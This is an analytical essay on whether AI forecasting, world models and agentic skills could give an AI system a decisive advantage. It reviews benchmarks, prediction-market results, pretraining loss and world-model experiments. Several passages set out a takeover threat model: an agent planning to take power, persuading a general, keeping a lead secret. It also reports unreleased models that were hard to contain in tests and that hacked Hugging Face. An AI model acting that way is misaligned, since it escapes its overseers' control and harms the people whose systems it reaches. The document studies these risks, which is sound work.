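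The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best AI systems. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14 and 16 per cent. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

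This comparison uses little human data. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, when 39 of them made forecasts on a single day. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this baseline within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals in controlled trials. The objection is fair, because the institute showed probable parity with talented people working alone in 2024 and did not test the systems against a team in 2026.

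Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment's remark in July that these professionals led "by a large margin" was therefore out of date by December. Even so, four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

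AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. They finished first, second and fifth on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. It was the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the scoring rewarded forecasts that were closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a bot that can follow the news continuously. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

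The same newsletter attributes the bots' success mainly to speed and breadth. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. In half an hour it can do research that would take the newsletter's author a week. Developers can also change a bot's instructions and rerun it on a past event as often as they like, giving it only data from before the event, whereas a person would remember the outcome.

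### Beating the market price

A trader makes money by knowing something the market price doesn't already reflect, so comparing a forecaster with the price is more informative here than comparing it with other forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price. On market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for a few looking good by luck.

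This test compared the forecasts with the price on the day they were due, although Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the price that the forecasters were shown, which was ten days older. The newer prices were harder to beat, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older ones. About a quarter of the entries on ForecastBench's main leaderboard beat the older price, though Dominus did not test how many of those were lucky.

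Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the newer price. Other people had already singled out both, so Dominus also tested each separately, without correcting for hundreds of tests, and each then beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003.

Cassi's edge over the market was larger, at 0.022, and some of it was probably luck. If an event's true chance is p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of

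p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

so replacing a wrong price with the true probability improves the expected score by the square of the price's error. An edge of 0.022 is the square of about 0.15. Even if Cassi's forecasts were perfect, the prices would typically have to be wrong by 15 percentage points. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, where errors that large are hard to believe.

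Some systems may do little more than adjust the price they are given. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The institute runs its own basic models both with and without the price. Dominus calculated that these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50 per cent earns 50 points. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. These models are simpler than the leading systems, whose developers don't disclose how they use prices, so the result doesn't show whether Cassi's system forecasts independently.

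The Financial Times ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment's superforecasters beat the market on those decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The sample is small and covers only one kind of decision, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the case shows how a system that relies on prices can be accurate without any advantage over other traders.

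### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and ForecastBench's results also come mostly from questions that resolve soon. Long-range skill takes a long time to measure in any forecaster, human or AI. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described by the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

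This matters less than it might seem, because an agent that can change course easily mainly needs short forecasts, as Millner and Heyen's model showed. It also needs to know what its own actions would cause, and the evidence on that is weaker.

Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory would do no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and persist into 2027. A forecaster could therefore get this conditional question right without knowing whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy, which is the causal question voters care about.

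About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told him they expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Causal forecasts are also harder to score, since nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

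A trader who makes small bets can ignore causation, because the bets hardly affect the events. But an agent planning to take power has to predict the effects of its own actions, such as what a general will do if it sends him a particular message. The forecasting tournaments don't test this, so a system could do very well in them and still plan badly.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. An AI system then proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The yearly underestimates make bad luck a less convincing explanation for this miss. Governments that rely on such forecasts to decide when to prepare for stronger systems may prepare too late.

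### What accuracy has bought

FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, put $100,000 into Kalshi, an American prediction market, and bets when its system's forecast differs from the market price. The Hindustan Times reports that the company's portfolio gained 6 per cent between June and early September 2026. A developer of Preseen's system turned $35 into $1.94 million over seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders.

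Summer multiplied his money about 55,000 times, which is like doubling it every two weeks. Newspapers report such results because they are extreme and don't report on the people who lost their $35, which is survivorship bias. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives anyone more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. But millions of Americans use Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket, and if a million people each started with $35 and kept staking everything on long shots, about 18 could match his result by luck.

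Luck is probably not the whole explanation. Few people bet so recklessly, fees make the odds worse than fair, and it would be quite a coincidence if the developer of a leading AI forecaster happened to get one of the six best returns. Other founders have made similar claims. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one whose company said it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. He believed the claim but allowed that the result could be chance. We lack a full list of the AI systems used for trading, including those that lost money.

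Even a skilled forecaster can win only as much as other traders are willing to bet. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and an AI system correctly puts the chance at 60 per cent. It should buy until the price reaches 60 cents. If other traders are offering only $2,000 worth of contracts below that price, at an average of 55 cents, the system can buy about 3,600 and expect to make five cents on each, or roughly $180. A more intelligent system that also arrived at 60 per cent would make no more. If Summer had kept up his rate of return for another seven months, he would have had more than $100 billion, but Alexander describes the whole prediction-market industry as worth only several billion.

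Stock and bond markets are far larger, so an advantage there could earn a great deal of money, but the competition is also much stronger. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told the Straits Times that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. If a fund gets its edge from a supplier, its rivals can buy the same edge. A FutureSearch forecast costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while a panel of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At those prices, good forecasts will spread quickly, which may make it hard for sellers to get rich from them.

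### Predicting text

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. It is the logarithmic score from training with the sign reversed, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results.

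If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent. The loss can never reach zero, because nobody could predict every choice a programmer makes. Pachocki does not know how low the loss can go.

Progress has recently become much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means average probability grew by roughly 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent in the second. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions the philosopher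 Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts that it is.

Loss also misses whatever a model gains from training by reward, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability:

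| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text almost equally well, yet o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o because OpenAI used rewards to train it to reason through problems. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third in capability. This is some evidence that power doesn't depend only on how accurately a system predicts, and that what the system has learned to do with its predictions can matter as much.

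### Doing paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents act. It gave them real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best published score, and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

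That is a very large improvement in 13 months, though the best agent still fails at most of the projects. If a plan had five steps, each as hard as a typical project, and the agent had one independent attempt at each, it would complete the plan about once in 80 tries (0.413⁵ ≈ 0.012). An agent that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody.

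The projects also come with clear instructions and a client who wants the work to succeed. Taking power from people who resist would be messier than ordinary office work, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even office work is messier than benchmarks suggest. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which the tasks AI systems could reliably complete were much shorter than forecasters had projected from benchmarks, and he finds that the gap is growing.

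### The five premises applied to present systems

No publicly available AI system understands the world in general much better than the best people do. Public systems forecast about as well as leading human forecasters, but faster and on far more questions at once. In some areas of mathematics and computer security, the strongest systems are well ahead of most experts. So the first premise, that an agent can have a much better world model than its rivals, holds in some fields but not yet in politics, where an agent seeking control would need such a model most.

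Better predictions lead to better decisions when the decision is a bet, but the link is less certain for more complicated decisions. *Telling the Future* observes that decision-makers struggle to use a single probability, because they need to know why something is likely and what would change it. AI systems have not been properly tested on causal questions, so it is plausible but largely unproven that a better world model gives present systems better plans.

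The weakest premise seems to be that rivals cannot catch up in time. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasters. The gap between the underlying models also seems small. According to thezvi, Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test. At the recent rate of progress, OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 is four to five months ahead. Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI, so other rivals may be further behind.

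A lead of a few months would still be dangerous if progress became fast enough. In Bostrom's example, six months was enough because the leading system took over most of the work of improving itself. There are signs of this kind of compounding. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a METR study of Anthropic that estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. He still thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

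Doubling the speed of research would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement then raised the speed again. If the speed stayed at double, the leader would make two years' progress each year, and so would a rival with similar tools. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further increases, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

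Present systems can carry out a great deal of a plan on computers, but little elsewhere without people's help. The money they have won so far would not pay for a small factory. But they do not need money to break into a network, and breaking into networks is where they have come closest to acting against people's wishes.

### When a company keeps its best model private

All the forecasting records above come from systems that their makers chose to enter in public contests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were discussing whether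 to reserve future models for internal use. One unreleased model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models also hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Secrecy would strengthen the weakest part of the dominance argument. Competitors can't buy forecasts from a private model, train their own models on its answers, or practise against it until they find its mistakes, as researchers did with KataGo. Markets and governments would have no public record of how well it predicts. The company could also keep secret any new scientific methods the model produced.

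It is hard to say how long such a lead would last. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that holding back the company's Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This suggests that keeping the model private did not stop rivals from advancing. It also means that recent leads at the frontier were about as long as the one in Bostrom's example. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can verify what the company says about its schedule.

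A private model would have less contact with the outside world, giving it fewer chances to persuade customers or learn from them. But it might have much more access inside the company, where it could write code, run experiments and help design its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face hack supports that, since the models involved reached other people's computers even though they had never been released.

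### Competition among AI systems

One objection to the dominance argument is that many AI systems will have similar abilities and will cancel out one another's advantages. Prediction markets may be an early example. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate them soon, and once most of the money follows similar forecasts, prices will already reflect those forecasts and any one system will have little left to win. Similarly, a hostile AI trying to break into a power grid might find another AI already guarding it.

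The market model supports part of this, since an accurate trader gains very slowly on a rival who is nearly right, so two good forecasters barely hurt each other. However, in the example where the true chance was 0.6, a trader who believed 0.59 would gain on one who believed 0.5 at a rate of 0.0199 per round, almost as fast as a perfect forecaster would. If the two good forecasters are AI systems and the poor one is the public, the systems would lose little to each other, but their competition would do almost nothing to protect the public, just as rivalry between Spanish commanders did not save the Incas.

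Defenders of the objection can answer that AI systems have owners. If thousands of companies and governments each controlled a capable system, the gains would be spread among them, and none could easily dominate the rest. Competition probably works this way at present, which is a good reason to doubt that any public system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. But this argument depends on the owners staying in control. Systems with similar training might also share weaknesses, so that one attack could defeat them all, or they might cooperate more easily with one another than with people.

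It also depends on the systems remaining close in ability. Veselovsky told the Straits Times that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems than his. Leaderboards would not show such a gap if the country with the better system never entered them.

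## Laboratory tests of the world models inside AI systems

An AI system can forecast events well in familiar conditions without having learned what causes those events. Researchers study this by training a neural network on data from a world they fully understand, such as a board game, a street map or a solar system, then checking how much of that world's structure the network has learned.

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to whether a system has a sound world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignored the discs already played and picked columns at random would choose a legal one more than 99 per cent of the time.

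### Finding a board inside a network

The best-known early test used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, without the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out of the training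 data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers used probes to find out what the network had learned. A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which change after every move. A probe is a much smaller network that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and the best were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. This comparison is necessary because even a random network preserves some information about the moves, which a probe can learn to use.

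A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers in the middle of a game until the probe gave a different colour for one square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change at several successive stages of the calculation, because later stages partly restored the real position.

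A probe can also fail because researchers train it to predict the wrong property. Li and colleagues had little success predicting each disc's colour with linear probes, which can only multiply the internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that these probes were wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. The network has to predict moves for both sides, so a disc's owner relative to the player about to move matters more than its colour.

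Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But when the models had to give two moves in a row, 3 to 6 per cent of their answers were illegal. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but earlier training on ordinary text often made a model worse at Othello.

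The network may represent only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further to fill in the whole board. The resulting boards often contained mistakes, but many of the faulty boards allowed exactly the right set of moves. These mistakes are broadly consistent with the earlier result, since an error rate of 1.7 per cent per square means about one wrong square on an average board. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. A network that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not.

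### Good directions from an impossible map

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues applied harder tests to networks that gave directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

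All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and at least 96 per cent of their complete routes were valid. A probe could identify the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90 per cent of the time.

If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route network did so in 10 per cent of cases, the traffic network in 5 per cent and the random-route network in 50 per cent. The test is strict, because a single continuation allowed after only one of the two routes counts as a failure. Still, the low scores show that a probe can find a fact in a network that makes little consistent use of it.

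The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-route network's journeys. They used real streets wherever they could, but they still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors in using a correct map do not explain the network's results.

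Finally, the researchers added detours. At each turn there was some chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
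| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data had just under 40 turns on average. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include at least one. The shortest-route network's success rate fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence against world models in language models and reports that performance collapsed when the researchers introduced detours. Performance did collapse in two of the networks, but the random-route network coped well with detours, even though the impossible map came from its journeys. A system can therefore be robust in practice even when its world model is wrong in many details.

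The random-route network seems to have done better because its training data was more varied. It also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the results, since the traffic network had about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and did slightly worse. The same tests on Li's Othello networks gave a similar result. A network trained on random games did well and could continue almost perfectly after unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

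This matters for the dominance argument because people could resist an AI system by doing things it had rarely seen, which seems to be how the Go attackers beat KataGo. A system trained mostly on competent, routine behaviour might then fail suddenly, as the shortest-route network did.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force that also covers tides and falling apples. Prediction doesn't always lead to such a law. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) imagine an object moving in a perfect circle. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grow in proportion to it, like the pull of a spring. If the two pulls are equally strong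 at the circle's radius, they produce exactly the same motion, and even an endless, perfect recording could not show which law is true. Releasing the object from rest at twice the radius could show this, because the spring-like pull would be eight times as strong there as the gravity-like one.

Real orbits are not perfect circles, so they contain more information. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and their star. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² above 0.9999).

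They then tested whether the network could use Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them. They gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets and trained it further to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor.

Next they trained the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was

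F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

and another was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which leaves out distance altogether. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the masses, relative positions and velocities directly. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The network may have had no way to work out the planets' masses, since a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied within each system. They also tested pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least weakens with distance, but it does so at the wrong rate, and the formula leaves out the second mass.

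### Changing how the network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the result to the way Vafa's network received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 labels, and at the start of training the network had no information about which labels stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues probed the network and could recover positions only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances this poorly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

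Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on a simpler problem, with one planet and a star of fixed mass, and entered positions as ordinary numbers instead of labels. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training positions taught the networks to recover from such errors, and they predicted orbits better than networks that used labels.

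What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, probes could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable (about 0.999) and the ellipse less so (about 0.9). The reason is that over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

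A network that is given only two of a planet's positions has to work out the planet's acceleration, which is the force on it divided by its mass, while one that is given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

This shows that the same general type of network can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone who did not know it would have had good reason to choose 100, because the networks with longer memories made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues also searched for forces only with probes and, unlike Vafa and colleagues, did not test whether their networks could use those forces in a new task.

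Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. In their most successful version, the network worked with positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal activity would change from one moment to the next. The researchers gave it 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one at right angles. The average rose from 0.337 with ordinary training to 0.544. If every prediction were off by the same angle, the error would have fallen from about 70 degrees to 57.

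This is still far from Newton's law, and it comes from a single training run. The network that learned force directions best also did not predict positions best. So in both studies, training only for more accurate predictions would not have led to the version closest to Newton's law.

### Larger models and models that reason

A network with 109 million weights trained only on orbits may be weak evidence about a frontier model, which is far larger and was trained on physics textbooks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the question to whether AI has moved from prediction to world models so far, not whether it could.

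His two studies did include some general language models. The 2024 study used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. The study also tested whether models accepted the same further clues after two different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, as they should. GPT-4 did so only 21 per cent of the time, and the best of the eight models tested, a version of Qwen 1.5, 53 per cent.

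The 2025 study gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a series of positions from each of five simulated solar systems. For 10 of the 450 positions in each series, the researchers included the strength of the force, without saying what those numbers represented. They asked the models to fill in the missing values, and most of the results were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was probably in recognizing that it applied. The result may be out of date, because these models are from the first half of 2025 and current models are much better at mathematics.

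Reasoning seems to help with maps. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) found that only models trained to reason before answering were good at reaching a target in surroundings described in text. Size alone was evidently not enough, since ordinary chat models with 70 to 123 billion weights almost never reached the target, even though they explored competently. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found that most models failed at mazes unless their instructions told them to reason explicitly. But as the taxi networks showed, a system can reach its destination without a coherent map.

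One likely reason for the improvement is that a reasoning model can keep track of its position in writing. An agent can also write a program that tests possible force laws against the data. Its world model then includes its notes and programs, which a probe of the network's internal activity would not detect. A fair test would let the agent use notes and programs and choose its own experiments, because reasoning could not identify the force behind Yuan and Liu's perfect circle from the recording alone.

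## Arguments over whether a trained model can create explanations

A network can predict orbits but miss Newton's law, perhaps because of its data or design, which researchers can change. David Deutsch's account of knowledge suggests a deeper cause, that learning patterns from data is the wrong kind of process for producing explanations. Others think trained models already create knowledge, and part of the dispute is over what "knowledge" and "new" mean.

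### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that scientists extract theories from observations. In Popper's account, people notice a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for mistakes in the guess. Observations help them reject bad guesses. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from 2025, Deutsch applies this even to learning from other people. He says a child has to guess what words mean, using other people's behaviour as clues, so everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language.

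Deutsch's standard is that a good explanation is hard to vary, because criticism is useless against an explanation that its supporters can adjust to fit whatever happens. The forum post *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* takes its title from this standard. Deutsch's example of an easily varied explanation, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter mourns her daughter's yearly absence. A different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. Winter really comes because the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for only half the year. This implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, and nobody could drop that implication without giving up the explanation.

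Deutsch told Sana that he may write twice as fast with language models, and he expects them to speed up progress as printing and the internet did. But he thinks they are heading in almost the opposite direction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. Digital Trends' *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person, not a program* reports his view that current models offer correlations rather than explanations. He thinks the obstacle to AGI is that nobody understands, even in principle, what kind of program creates explanations. He doesn't think brains have any power that computers lack.

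Deutsch has given two answers about what would change his mind. He told Sana that the sign would be a theory, not something in a machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why any program with a certain property would have it. But he also accepted a test that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put to him on 24 September 2025 (date from SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a quantum theory of gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters to him because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into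 output.

Every living physicist would fail this test too, so failing it is only weak evidence that a system can't create explanations. The test also combines two abilities, choosing a question and finding an explanation, and a system could have the second without the first. Finding explanations would be enough for the dominance argument, because a company could choose the questions.

Deutsch made these statements before the mathematical discoveries of 2026. He told the investor Naval in *Deutsch Files III* that a mathematical discovery is a conjecture about what is necessarily true, and that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other kind. So he can't discount a proof by an AI system merely because it is mathematics.

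He also doubts that an AGI would have much advantage over people. He told Sana that if it thought faster, that would be because it ran on a faster computer, and people can use fast computers too. In his view, extra copies would add little because they would all do the same thing. Neither argument seems strong, since a person can use a fast computer to calculate but can't run her own mind on one, and a company could give each copy a different problem.

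### Einstein's route to general relativity

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that LLMs lack abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain what has been observed. Zahavy relies on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white and a handful came from the bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If every handful so far has been white, we can infer by induction that all the beans in the bag probably are. If we find some white beans on the table beside the bag, we might guess, by abduction, that they came from it.

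Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that scientific invention needs. His evidence is the history of general relativity.

Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its errors would have found almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory of gravity when Einstein began to look beyond it in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, which is why all bodies fall with the same acceleration. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than predicted, by 43 arcseconds per century, or one full turn in about three million years. Astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. The same reasoning had led Le Verrier to Neptune. Zahavy argues that the trained system, too, would have added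 a planet before it gave up flat space.

Einstein started from an imagined experience instead. He realized that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and by 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

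The next stage was more like a search. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and came close to the final equations by 1913. They rejected that approach because they wrongly believed it would not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak, and Einstein took two more years to return to it. He presented the finished equations on 25 November 1915.

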